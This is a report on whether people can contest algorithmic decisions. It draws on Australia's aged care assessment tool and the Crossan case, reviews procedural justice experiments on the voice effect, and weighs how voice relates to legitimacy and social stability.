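# Perceived ability to contest AI-mediated decisions and its effect on social stability

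## What it means to contest a decision made with AI

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence and simpler automated systems to help decide who gets welfare payments, home care, loans and job interviews, and whose posts stay visible online. Many of these decisions come with some way to object. Researchers in psychology, law and political science have studied how this affects people, particularly whether those who believe they can challenge a decision accept it more readily even when they lose. Some also argue that this belief helps keep a society peaceful, because people with a working channel for complaint have less reason to disobey or turn violent. That argument has several steps, which need different kinds of evidence.

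### A refusal and the steps after it

Graham Crossan was 80 and had advanced motor neurone disease, which is fatal, when Australia's aged care system refused him more help at home. He could no longer walk, eat or speak independently, and he relied on a ventilator to breathe. According to HelloCare's *Algorithm denies Melbourne man with MND critical home care funding* (2026), which retold a report by the national broadcaster ABC, his funding had once paid for at least 14 hours of care a week, but rising costs had cut that to about nine and a half. His wife Gaynor, 79, provided the rest of his care and had injured herself several times trying to move him. The couple expected the highest level of home support but received a letter refusing any increase.

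An algorithm had produced that answer, without any official weighing up his case. Since November 2025, assessors have gathered the facts and entered them into a program, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm has turned them into a funding classification. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, explains that assessors cannot change the classification even when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *aged care single assessment system*, so it is about as simple as an "AI" decision gets. That simplicity makes little difference to the decision subject (the person the decision is about), who receives a computed result in the post and has to work out what to do about it.

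Contesting a decision involves notice, reasons, submission, review and remedy. Notice is the decision letter, and My Aged Care, the government's information service, gives people 28 days from receiving it to ask for an internal review. People need reasons to object to anything specific, and the Crossans had little to go on. Gaynor said the letter essentially stated that "after careful consideration" her husband was not eligible. The tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, as Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out, so an applicant who suspects a mistake has many places to look. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, later found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override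 for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

A request for review must be in writing and explain why the person wants one, and it can include new evidence. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*, the reviewer is either the original decision maker or a colleague of equal rank who took no part in the decision. The reviewer has 90 days to uphold the decision, change it or make a new one. Anyone still unhappy can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. In the guide's example, Margaret, a 78-year-old who has had several falls, sends in updated medical records and a letter from her doctor, and the reviewer moves her from medium to high priority.

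Gaynor Crossan also wrote in. By early March 2026 she had received confirmation that her letter had arrived, but no promise of anything more. Jo Whitehouse of the patient organisation MND Victoria said that people with motor neurone disease may not survive a 90-day wait.

Liao counted 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, 102 had no legal standing, and the remaining 65 have no stated outcome. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the authority changes in the appellant's favour, is at most 22% of all finalised requests, or at most 59% if only the affirmed and altered decisions count. Both calculations are valid, but they give very different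 impressions of the system. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, cannot be calculated because Liao does not give the number of adverse decisions.

### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

Contestability is the degree to which a decision subject can challenge a decision and make the authority change it if it is wrong. An office that settled every appeal by tossing a coin would reverse about half of the decisions appealed but still offer poor contestability, because it would reverse sound decisions as often as wrong ones.

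Computer scientists have mostly worked on recourse rather than contestation. In recourse, a person accepts the decision and changes their circumstances to get a better one next time. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got them an interview, and looks for one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse takes the decision to be correct, while someone contesting it starts from the presumption that it may not be. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns future decisions and assumes cooperation, while contestation concerns a past decision and is adversarial. An applicant who contests a rejection suspects an error, and the company may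 well not want it found.

Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know about things they can't change, such as whether they would have got the interview had they been white, with everything else the same. A company can give plenty of useful advice about next time without answering that question, because such advice covers only what a person can change. Recourse barely makes sense in a case like Crossan's, where the nearest equivalent would be to get sicker and apply again.

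Freiesleben and colleagues formally define what makes a decision "wrong". A bank, for example, wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let *y* = 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The ideal decision is *d\** = *y*. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the bank looks at features *x*, such as salary and existing debt, and lends when the probability of repayment given those features, *p(x)*, is above some threshold *τ*. This rule gives the decision *d(x)*. The bank does not know *p(x)* exactly either, so it bases the actual decision on a model's estimate of the probability and a file on the applicant that may contain mistakes.

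An actual decision that differs from *d\** is "normatively contestable" in their terms, and one that differs from *d(x)* is "epistemically contestable". A decision can be one without being the other. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to a woman with a thin credit history who would have repaid it. If her features do put her below the threshold and the bank applied its policy correctly, the refusal is normatively contestable because it fails the bank's own aim, but it is not epistemically contestable because the bank followed its procedure.

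Three kinds of evidence, they argue, should make a decision maker back down on its own principles:

- equally well-supported models disagree about this person;
- the file contains a false entry, and correcting it changes the result;
- some further fact about the person, which the model never considered, overrides the prediction.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. This definition is sensible for deciding what information people are owed, but it leaves out much of what an applicant cares about. Under the Australian scheme, an applicant can start a review with just a written request that gives reasons, but getting the result changed is harder.

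Human involvement further complicates contesting a decision. Huang and Grote note that where an official has the final say, the person has to find out both what the model recommended and what the official did with it, since an official can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. In the Australian system, by contrast, people supply the inputs and an algorithm then computes the result. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, published in The Medical Republic, reports the department's defence that the algorithm relies on what assessors document. If so, an objector may end up arguing that the assessor described them badly. Under the escalation route that the government has since added for complex cases, assessors can change the inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

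### One person's case and the general rule

People also object to rules. A student accused of cheating with AI can deny using it or argue that using it shouldn't count as cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues deal only with objections like the denial, not with disputes over the school's norms. In practice, people often raise both kinds of objection together. MND Australia cited the Crossans in its *open letter regarding the integrated assessment tool and aged care*, then asked for general changes, namely clear criteria and a power for clinicians to override plainly inappropriate results.

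In June 2026 the government did change a rule. Health minister Butler announced in *Priority aged care support for Australians with MND* that everyone with the disease would get urgent priority for home support, including people already assessed and waiting, without having to prove an error in their own file. But priority only determines how soon funding arrives. Because a separate algorithm sets the amount, a person in Crossan's position could benefit from the new rule and still need to contest his classification.

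The burden of proof also shifts. Huang and Grote observe that a person contesting one decision has to find the error themselves, whereas the developers and users of a model have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. Butler defends the tool in this general way, citing more consistent allocation and a fall in median waits for an assessment from a peak of about ten months to under one. Crossan's result could still be wrong even if all of that is true. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct, so its report doesn't establish whether Crossan's was. A person also has more influence in an appeal, where their evidence can be decisive, than in a public consultation on a rule. Even a perfectly honest consultation gives each of thousands of participants very little power over the outcome.

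### Feeling heard and having influence

Felt voice is a person's belief that they could state their case and that someone considered it. Actual influence is the probability that stating the case changes the decision. All four combinations of high and low felt voice and actual influence occur, although people often speak as though the two rise and fall together.

| | High actual influence | Low actual influence |
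|---|---|---|
| **High felt voice** | Margaret sends new medical evidence; a reviewer considers it and raises her priority. | An applicant talks at length to a kind, attentive assessor whose impressions have no effect on the result. |
| **Low felt voice** | A man corrects a wrong figure on a web form, hears from nobody, and later finds that his payment has gone up. | A computer cancels a welfare payment without anyone considering the recipient's circumstances. |

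The attentive assessor is realistic. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* describes the aged care assessment as lengthy and wide-ranging. At a Senate inquiry covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of assessors was if they could not override the algorithm and their qualitative input did not count. Some applicants presumably leave such a conversation feeling that somebody finally listened. The cancelled payment is realistic too, since the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises a 2025 Australian investigation into automatic cancellations of this kind.

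Researchers can measure felt voice by asking people. Actual influence is harder to measure because it is a probability, and a single case shows only the outcome. Margaret might have had good odds and still lost. Her satisfaction would also have reflected outcome favourability, which is whether the decision gave her what she wanted. People who win are likely to remember the process kindly. Procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reached its decision, is meant to be separate from outcome favourability. The best-known finding about procedural justice is that people judge a procedure fairer when they may speak in it, which is called the voice effect.

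Researchers disagree about why people rate a procedure as fairer when they can voice their views, and much of the evidence depends on whether those people believed they could influence the decision. Suppose a council has already chosen the site for a new depot. It could tell residents that the decision is final but that it would still like to hear their views, which is openly non-binding voice. Or it could invite them to help choose the site and then discard their letters unread, which is sham voice. Residents have no influence in either case, but in the second they may believe they do. If they rate the sham procedure as fair, they may only be responding to influence they wrongly think they have. If they rate the openly non-binding one as fairer than having no chance to speak, hope of changing that decision can't be the explanation, provided they believed what the council told them.

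A review is a sham only if someone intends it to be, so slow or careless review doesn't qualify by itself. There is no public evidence that anyone meant to ignore Gaynor Crossan's unanswered request, though the distinction may not have mattered much to her.

### From a complaints channel to social peace

The argument that links contestability with social stability runs roughly like this:

1. An authority offers people a channel for objecting or commenting.
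2. People feel that they can state their case and that someone considers it.
3. They therefore judge the procedure to be fair.
4. That judgement supports legitimacy, the belief that the authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it.
5. People who hold this belief comply, and people who lose it become more likely to disobey or to join in unrest.

The kind of evidence available differs from link to link. An experimenter can let some participants speak and not others, then ask all of them an hour later how fair the procedure was, but can't randomly assign countries to a legitimacy crisis. Effects also weaken along the chain. If, for illustration, a change of one standard deviation at each step moved the next by half a standard deviation, the effect over four links would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect in most studies.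 We can therefore infer rather little about the bottom of the list from strong results at the top.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes the case for the later steps. On this view, people comply and cooperate with a power partly because they regard it as rightful, and a system can perform well without being regarded that way. Social media companies let far more people publish, but still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. Abiri wants authorities to give reasons that ordinary people can follow and to offer a credible review of contested decisions. The argument is theoretical and draws on earlier research, notably by the psychologist Tom Tyler. Abiri also warns that fairness may not lead to legitimacy. A platform's appeals body may persuade users that moderators apply the rules properly without persuading them that the company should be writing the rules.

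An appeal that corrects a mistake also removes a grievance, whether or not the person felt heard. The man whose payment went up has less to be angry about, even if he found the web form impersonal.

In this report, social stability means that mass disobedience, violent protest and political violence are rare. A stable society can still have conflict. The dispute over the aged care tool has so far led to an Ombudsman's investigation, an open letter from 21 federal politicians and a bill in the Senate, none of which is instability. Instability would be large-scale nonnormative collective action, meaning group action that breaks a society's rules for protest, such as sabotage or violence. Those rules may be bad. For example, a silent march is nonnormative where the law bans all demonstrations.

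So a stable order can be thoroughly unjust. People keep quiet because they are afraid or exhausted, or because they don't know that a mistake was made about them. The Crossans were largely housebound and were never going to riot, whatever they thought of the decision. An authority that listened sympathetically to everyone but corrected nothing might even see less unrest than one that published its errors and let people dispute them.

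## Why being heard makes a decision seem fairer

Research on procedural justice began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people rate different ways of settling a dispute. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, notes that an enormous literature has grown from that work. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker found that people generally preferred trials in which each side presents its own evidence, even after allowing for who won. The parties to such a trial have no power over the verdict, so what do they gain from speaking?

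### Control over the process and over the decision

In a 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control that the parties to a dispute might have. Decision control is the extent to which the parties can dictate the result. Process control is the extent to which they control the information behind the decision, including what anyone looks for and what the decision maker sees. Two people haggling over a used car have both. In an English or American trial, the judge or jury has all the decision control, but the parties investigate the case themselves and choose what evidence to present. In the inquisitorial trials common in continental Europe, the court also collects the evidence and hears from the parties when it sees fit, so they have little control of either kind.

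Someone without decision control can still have a lot of influence over the outcome. A litigant can't dictate the verdict, but her witness may change the judge's mind. Applicants in the Australian aged care system start with no decision control and not much process control. They gain some process control if they ask for a review and send in evidence such as a letter from their doctor.

A drawback of giving the parties process control is that they leave out facts that hurt their case. Sevier describes an experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker in which participants gathered facts for a court. Those acting as one side's advocate passed on almost none of the facts that counted against their client, while neutral investigators passed on favorable and unfavorable facts at about the same rate. Thibaut and Walker therefore wanted inquisitorial bodies to settle scientific questions, where everybody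 gains from a correct answer. They recommended adversarial hearings wherever one side's gain is the other's loss, which they thought was true of every legal case.

The public seems to disagree with them. In Sevier's experiments, people thought that a trial over who committed a murder was mainly about finding the truth. They were also more willing to accept a court's decision when the court's procedure suited the purpose of the case. Decisions about care funding don't fit this scheme neatly, because whether a man can feed himself is a question of fact, but how much of a limited budget he should get is not.

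People also don't always want more control for themselves. *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures* reports a survey of 413 civil litigants in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party has control, and they particularly liked having a lawyer speak for them. They least liked procedures that had them speak freely with the other side. So "voice" need not mean talking in person, and a written appeal drafted by somebody else may serve just as well. But the litigants were surveyed shortly after their cases began, and some may have felt differently after losing.

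### Better odds or a sign of respect

Thibaut and Walker proposed the instrumental explanation of the voice effect, which is that people value process control because it helps them get the result they want. A tenant who can show a judge her rent receipts is less likely to lose her flat, so she thinks well of a procedure that lets her show them.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the group-value explanation for why being heard makes a decision seem fairer in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they infer it partly from how the group's authorities treat them. A judge who hears a tenant out gives her reason to think that she counts as a full member of the community. If Lind and Tyler are right, the tenant may value a hearing even when the judge has no power to help her.

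An ordinary hearing gives people a better chance of a favorable decision and is also a sign of respect, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes the decision seem fairer. When a council invites comments on a depot but says openly that it has already chosen the site and won't change it, the invitation offers only the sign of respect.

The balance between instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for speaking up may also depend on the situation. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice* (Barry and Shapiro, 2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's non-instrumental reasons mattered more when they had little instrumental reason to speak up. This makes sense because someone with a good chance of getting her money back probably isn't thinking much about whether the official respects her.

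### The experiment with a goal of ten

In the best-known attempt to separate the explanations, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had 179 male undergraduates draw up schedules. Every student ended up with the same goal of 10 schedules, but they differed in whether and when they could comment on the goal.

| Condition | What happened | Perceived control (mean) | Judged fairness (mean) |
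|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | The experimenter announced a goal of 10. | 1.68 | 2.43 |
| Voice after the decision | The experimenter announced a goal of 10, then asked for opinions while making clear that they could not change it. | 2.52 | 3.15 |
| Voice before the decision | The experimenter proposed a goal of 12, asked for opinions, then set the goal at 10. | 3.26 | 3.70 |

The fairness ratings give some support to both explanations. Students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure 0.72 points fairer than those who never spoke, although nothing they said could affect the goal. The instrumental explanation does not easily account for this difference. But students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure another 0.55 points fairer, which suggests that influence matters too.

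The perceived control ratings complicate this. The students who spoke after the decision reported more control than those who never spoke, even though the experimenter had told them they had none. Perhaps they didn't quite believe this. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites later research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought their words might still affect the outcome. If the students thought so too, that mistaken belief may explain part of the 0.72 points.

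Lind, Kanfer and Earley tried to address this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The three voice conditions accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings. After the researchers statistically removed the part of the ratings that varied with perceived control, the conditions accounted for 3%. This figure would be about zero if voice made the procedure seem fairer only by making students feel in control, and near 19% if control were irrelevant.

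So perceived control overlapped with about five-sixths of the effect. The paper concluded that both explanations are partly right, because people value voice largely for the sense of control it gives them, but also for some other reason.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but the 3% is a poor estimate of how much the group-value explanation contributes. It could be too high, because a questionnaire measures perceived control imperfectly. Adjusting for the scores removes only part of control's effect, so a remainder would appear even if control explained everything. The 3% could also be too low. A student who felt respected might have reported more control for that reason, in which case the analysis attributed some of the effect of respect to control. All of these ratings came from the same people in the same session, so statistical analysis cannot establish which feeling came first.

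### Problems with the design

The students who spoke before the decision saw the goal drop from 12 to 10 afterwards. Everyone ended up with the same goal, but only this group got an apparent concession and visible evidence that someone had listened. Their higher ratings therefore combine the effect of speaking early with the effect of seeming to win something. Proposing a goal of 10 and keeping it there would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

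The comparison between silence and voice after the decision doesn't have this problem, because the goal started at 10 and stayed there for both groups. So the experiment's evidence for a non-instrumental effect is in one way better than its evidence for an instrumental one, though it still depends on whether the students believed that their opinions couldn't matter.

The stakes were also very low. At worst, a student had to draw up a few more schedules than he would have liked. It's easy to be satisfied with a polite hearing when you have almost nothing to lose, and the experiment can't tell us whether Gaynor Crossan would have been satisfied with one. (The authors themselves warned that an authority could abuse the effect by inviting opinions that it meant to ignore.)

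The reactions of male American undergraduates do not represent everyone's. *Culture and Procedural Justice* compared how people reacted to having little say in decisions across countries with different levels of power distance, meaning how far people accept that power is unequally shared. Lacking a say reduced people's commitment to their organisation more in the United States and Germany than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong. A further study within a single culture found a similar pattern among individuals with different views on unequal power, which makes it less likely that an unrelated difference between the countries explains the result. The preference for adversarial trials also varies. Sevier cites a study in which Americans thought them fairer than inquisitorial trials, while Dutch participants thought the opposite.

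### Where an appeal fits

In the 1990 experiment, students who spoke early could affect the goal, or at least appeared to, while those who spoke late could not. An appeal comes late but can still change the result, so it matches neither condition.

Some definitions leave out appeals. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes process control as how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision is made. An appeal could fit this description if the review is treated as a new decision, which is roughly correct in law for the Australian scheme because the reviewer can make one. But the applicant has already been refused and may have taken the refusal as an insult. She also has to persuade an organisation that it made a mistake, whereas the students only had to say whether a proposed number seemed too high.

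The two explanations suggest different ways to make an appeal seem fair. On the instrumental explanation, an appeal seems fairer when the appellant thinks she has a good chance of winning, so publishing a high reversal rate should help and publishing a low one should hurt. On the group-value explanation, it matters more that the reviewer reads her letter properly and answers its points. A standard reply that reversed the refusal without mentioning anything she wrote would seem fair to her on the instrumental explanation, but perhaps not on the group-value one. We can't predict her fairness rating by picking a number between 3.15 and 3.70.

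### Having the chance and using it

An authority can't make everyone use the appeal it offers, so it matters whether the offer alone makes a procedure seem fairer or whether people have to speak before it seems fairer to them.

Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, found that among 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. Students spoke up more if they thought it would make a difference, were conscientious, or were confident in their ability to speak up. Some people may therefore stay silent because they see no point in speaking, not because they consent.

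A later experiment, *Disentangling the effects of voice* (Avery and Quiñones, 2002), complicated the result. In a simulated exercise to design an orientation week, it separated whether the 102 undergraduates had an opportunity to speak, whether they thought they had one, how much they spoke and whether they thought speaking had any effect. Earlier studies had often treated these as one. Believing they had an opportunity made the procedure seem fairer to participants, beyond the effect of actually having one. The effect of speaking depended on whether it seemed to achieve anything. The lowest fairness ratings came from people who had no official opportunity, saw little opportunity and spoke a lot anyway to no effect.

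These people are somewhat like a claimant who keeps sending an office letters it never asked for. Speaking takes time and effort, and someone who has made that effort for nothing has more to resent than someone who never tried. But Avery and Quiñones had only 81 participants for some of their analyses, which is a small sample for detecting how two influences combine, so the finding needs repeating in a larger one.

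*Fair process matters* provides evidence from outside the laboratory, using survey experiments in six countries to study public participation in drafting constitutions. Such participation usually has little effect on the text. Taking part did little to raise people's support for the constitution, but broader signs that the process was fair could raise it significantly. People may well judge a procedure by what it seems to offer the public in general, including those who never use it.

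### Does voice make people expect to win?

The instrumental explanation rests on the assumption that people who get to speak think their chances of a favorable decision have improved. Researchers argued about the explanation for decades without testing this assumption directly. Hildreth and colleagues tested it in 2014 by asking people to predict the result before they knew it.

In the first of two experiments, 129 students listed as many uses as they could for a cardboard box. The experimenter told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some then had four minutes to explain in writing why a judge should consider their ideas more creative than other people's. The experimenter told the rest that this step was normally included but would be skipped this time, and they wrote about their home towns instead.

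Students who could make their case were nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation more optimistic about winning than those who couldn't. They can't all have been right, since exactly half would win whatever anyone wrote. Hildreth and colleagues explain this by a known tendency to overlook advantages that everyone shares. In an earlier study that they describe, students put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70% in a quiz on television sitcoms but at only 6% in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, even though their opponent would probably find the same quiz easy or hard too. Another, simpler explanation may be that spending four minutes arguing for their ideas convinced students that the ideas were good, whatever they thought of the procedure.

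Students' optimism about winning did not explain why making their case led them to see the procedure as fairer. Those who made their case rated its fairness at 6.88 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.48 for those who did not, but fairness ratings had almost no correlation with expectations of winning (0.035). According to the paper's abstract, expectations account for part of the effect on fairness, but the mediation tests in both experiments showed no sign of this.

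The 1990 result, in which perceived control seemed to account for most of the effect, may still fit with this, because people can feel in control without expecting to win. A defendant may feel that she ran her own defence and still expect a conviction. People may like control for its own sake, or they may take it as another sign that the authority respects them. If so, much of the effect that Lind, Kanfer and Earley counted as instrumental was not.

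Voice accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings in 1990 but only about 3% in each of the 2014 experiments, where students rated fairness before learning the result and so had seen no concession. The tasks and questionnaires were too different for an exact comparison, but one would expect such a gap if the cut from 12 to 10 caused much of the 1990 effect.

The second experiment, with 355 people, also asked participants whether they felt valued, for example whether they thought the experimenter cared about their well-being. Feeling valued did help explain why people with a voice gave higher fairness ratings than people whom the experimenter had openly refused a voice. This supports the group-value explanation, but the scores for fairness and for feeling valued had a correlation of 0.67, so the two sets of questions may measure nearly the same thing.

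For an authority that runs an appeals system, the raised forecasts may be the more important finding. An invitation to appeal can raise people's hopes too high even if nobody promises them anything, and they may become angry if they later learn that they were ignored.

### When people expect to be asked

The second experiment also had a group who heard nothing about making a case and wrote about their home towns. They rated the procedure at 6.28, between the 6.58 of those with a voice and the 6.09 of those openly refused one. The difference between the two groups without a voice was small enough to be chance, but those openly refused one felt less valued. Feeling valued didn't explain why people with a voice rated the procedure higher than those who heard nothing. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that people who heard nothing had no particular reason to expect a say, and so didn't miss it.

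The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed the consistency rule as one of several criteria for a fair procedure. Under this rule, a procedure should treat everyone alike and stay the same over time. By this standard, being refused a hearing that other people get is worse than having no hearing when nobody gets one. An aged care applicant who learns that complex cases can be escalated but hers doesn't qualify is in a similar position to people who were openly refused a hearing.

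Voice can make a procedure seem less fair when it breaks the consistency rule. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, led some participants to expect no say in a decision. Those who were then given a say judged the procedure less fair than those who were not. One possible explanation is that people dislike a change in the rules halfway through, and a surprise invitation to comment might make them wonder what is going on.

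The relative importance of voice and consistency may also vary between people. Summereder, Streicher and Batinic compared the two in *Voice or Consistency* because they reasoned that people who accept large differences in power tend to prefer structure and stability. Such people might find an authority fair enough if it applies the same rule to everyone, even without asking anyone's opinion. Defenders of a standardised algorithm could cite this in its favour, although an algorithm can also make the same mistake consistently.

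### More recent tests

Later experiments have mostly found that voice still has an effect, including on behaviour. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) reports an experiment in which a person with no money at stake divided a sum between two others. When one of the two could first say what division he thought fair, he later treated the decision maker more kindly, whatever the decision had been. The effect is therefore hard to attribute to gratitude for a favourable decision. Instrumental motives may still have played a part, since people spoke before the decision and could reasonably hope to affect it.

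In *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) looked for limits to this effect in legal settings. They suggest that people's reactions to fair treatment may depend on whether they attribute what happened to something outside themselves. That could matter when a person can blame a refusal on an algorithm, though we can't tell from this alone whether a hearing would then help more or less.

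The closest thing to a direct replication is an accounting study, *The Impact Of Procedural And Distributive Justice On Satisfaction And Manufacturing Performance* (Lindquist and Rausch, 2021). It repeated Lindquist's 1995 experiment, in which people did manual production work towards a target. Some could voice an opinion, some could vote and some had no input. In both studies, people who could only voice an opinion were more satisfied with the task and with very demanding targets than people who could only vote or had no input. In the 2021 study, they also performed better.

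Most other follow-up studies had not reproduced the original findings. Lindquist and Rausch attribute this to different measures and the use of mental tasks instead of manual ones. They may be right, but an effect that appears only with one set of measures and one kind of work is less general than the early literature suggested. The evidence would also be stronger if researchers unconnected with the original study had found the effect.

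The vote did poorly even though a vote should give people more decision control than a chance to comment. Lindquist and Rausch attribute this to "pseudo-participation", meaning that people suspected their vote was only for show.

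## How much procedure matters compared with the result

In the 1990 schedule experiment, every student ended up with the same goal. That design works well for testing whether voice has an effect, but it can't show how large that effect is compared with the effect of winning or losing. An authority deciding whether to spend money on friendlier hearings or more accurate decisions would want that comparison. Political scientists have measured both effects, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

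### A vote in 49 Indonesian villages

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports some of the best evidence that procedure matters. The study covered 49 villages in a government programme, funded by a World Bank loan, that paid for small works such as roads and irrigation. Each village put forward two proposals, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. Normally a meeting picked each proposal from a list of the hamlets' suggestions. Anyone could attend, but in villages averaging 2,200 people only about 48 did, most of them officials or chosen representatives.

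Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to replace their meetings with a direct vote, while the other 32 kept theirs. In the villages that voted, turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

The vote barely affected what kind of general project a village chose. In voting villages 59% of these projects were roads or bridges, compared with 61% in meeting villages. The vote did change some locations, with women's projects going to poorer hamlets more often and general projects to more central ones.

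Opinions changed much more. The share of villagers who said the project matched their wishes at least somewhat was 21 percentage points higher in voting villages. The share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher, and satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute to the construction, mainly their labour.

Olken gives two reasons to think that people weren't just happier with the new locations. Men and women both voted on the general project and became more satisfied with it, but only women voted on the women's project, and only they became more satisfied with that one. Most of the effect also remained after he adjusted for where the project was and how much each person had wanted it.

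The same adjustments allow a rough comparison between procedure and result. People rated how well the project matched their wishes, and Olken converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Holding a vote raised the rating by 0.059, while locating the project in a person's own hamlet raised it by 0.096. So even here the result seems to have mattered more, at least for a question about people's own wishes.

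A single ballot among 807 rarely changes the result, but together the voters did choose their village's proposal. The experiment is therefore no evidence that sham voice works. It didn't test how people would have reacted if the village head had collected the ballots and then picked his own favourite.

Olken interviewed people before a committee from all the local villages had decided which proposals to fund, and it later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. He warns that the extra satisfaction might fade if votes kept producing the same projects. The vote also led to a lot of lobbying. In one village, the head persuaded a hamlet to back another hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for the first hamlet later. Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals, but if they were common, some of the satisfaction was about results.

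### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that governments can do little to make people accept unwelcome policies by changing how they make decisions. They first reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 described experiments that changed the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The other 448 articles were observational, so they could show that people who think a procedure is fair tend to react well to its result, but not that improving the procedure would make people react better.

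The correlation could also arise because people who get what they want speak well of everything that led to it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers measured four effects:

- **A:** the procedure affects how fair people think it is;
- **B:** judged fairness affects how willing they are to accept the decision;
- **C:** the result affects how fair they think the procedure is;
- **D:** the result affects their acceptance directly.

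The procedure's effect on acceptance through judged fairness is A × B. The result's total effect is D + (C × B).

In one experiment, 312 adult travellers recruited at Gothenburg's central station imagined a decision about banning religious symbols in local schools. Some read that citizens had decided by referendum, and others that expert administrators had decided. On a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised judged fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale raised acceptance by 0.378. Multiplying these gives the referendum's effect on acceptance through fairness, which is 0.108. A tiny direct effect in the other direction reduces the total effect to 0.097.

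Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.323 directly (D). It also raised judged fairness by 0.196 (C), which raised acceptance by another 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378), for a total of 0.397. The result therefore had about four times the effect of the procedure, even though a referendum is probably the most persuasive procedure a democratic government has.

Other experiments used real decisions. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class decided. The table gives results from five of the experiments.

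| What differed | Participants | Procedure's effect on judged fairness | Procedure's total effect on acceptance | Result's total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts (imagined ban on religious symbols) | 312 | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Referendum or local council (imagined ban on begging) | 1,001 | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.416 |
| Discussion or none before experts decided (real money) | 118 | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
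| Discussion or none before a class vote (real money) | 96 | −0.038 | 0.014 | 0.364 |
| Class vote with or without interference (real money) | 210 | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |

The third row is closest to the experiments on voice. Pupils who could discuss the choice before experts made it thought the procedure was fairer, as the voice effect predicts, but they were hardly more willing to accept the decision.

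Across the 27 main experiments, the median total effect was 0.04 for the procedure and 0.34 for the result. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the result's effect as about twice as strong, which understates their figures, because it was at least twice as strong in all but one experiment. The 27 experiments are not fully independent, because several drew on the same groups of people. But the begging experiment, a separate check on a national sample of adults, shows the same pattern.

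### Comparing a win with a loss, and one decent procedure with another

These numbers depend on what the researchers compared. For the result, they compared getting what you want with not getting it, the largest difference a yes-or-no decision allows. For the procedure, they mostly compared arrangements that Swedes would find acceptable anyway, such as a council vote and a referendum. This smaller difference would tend to produce a smaller effect.

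The last row of the table supports this objection. In that experiment, the experimenters in some classes openly favoured the option that had lost the vote and made everyone vote again. Avoiding this interference raised acceptance by 0.135, the largest effect of procedure in any of the nine classroom experiments. The studies may therefore show only that a decent authority gains little by improving its procedures further, and not that an authority can treat people badly without losing acceptance. Their conclusion is about a decent democratic authority.

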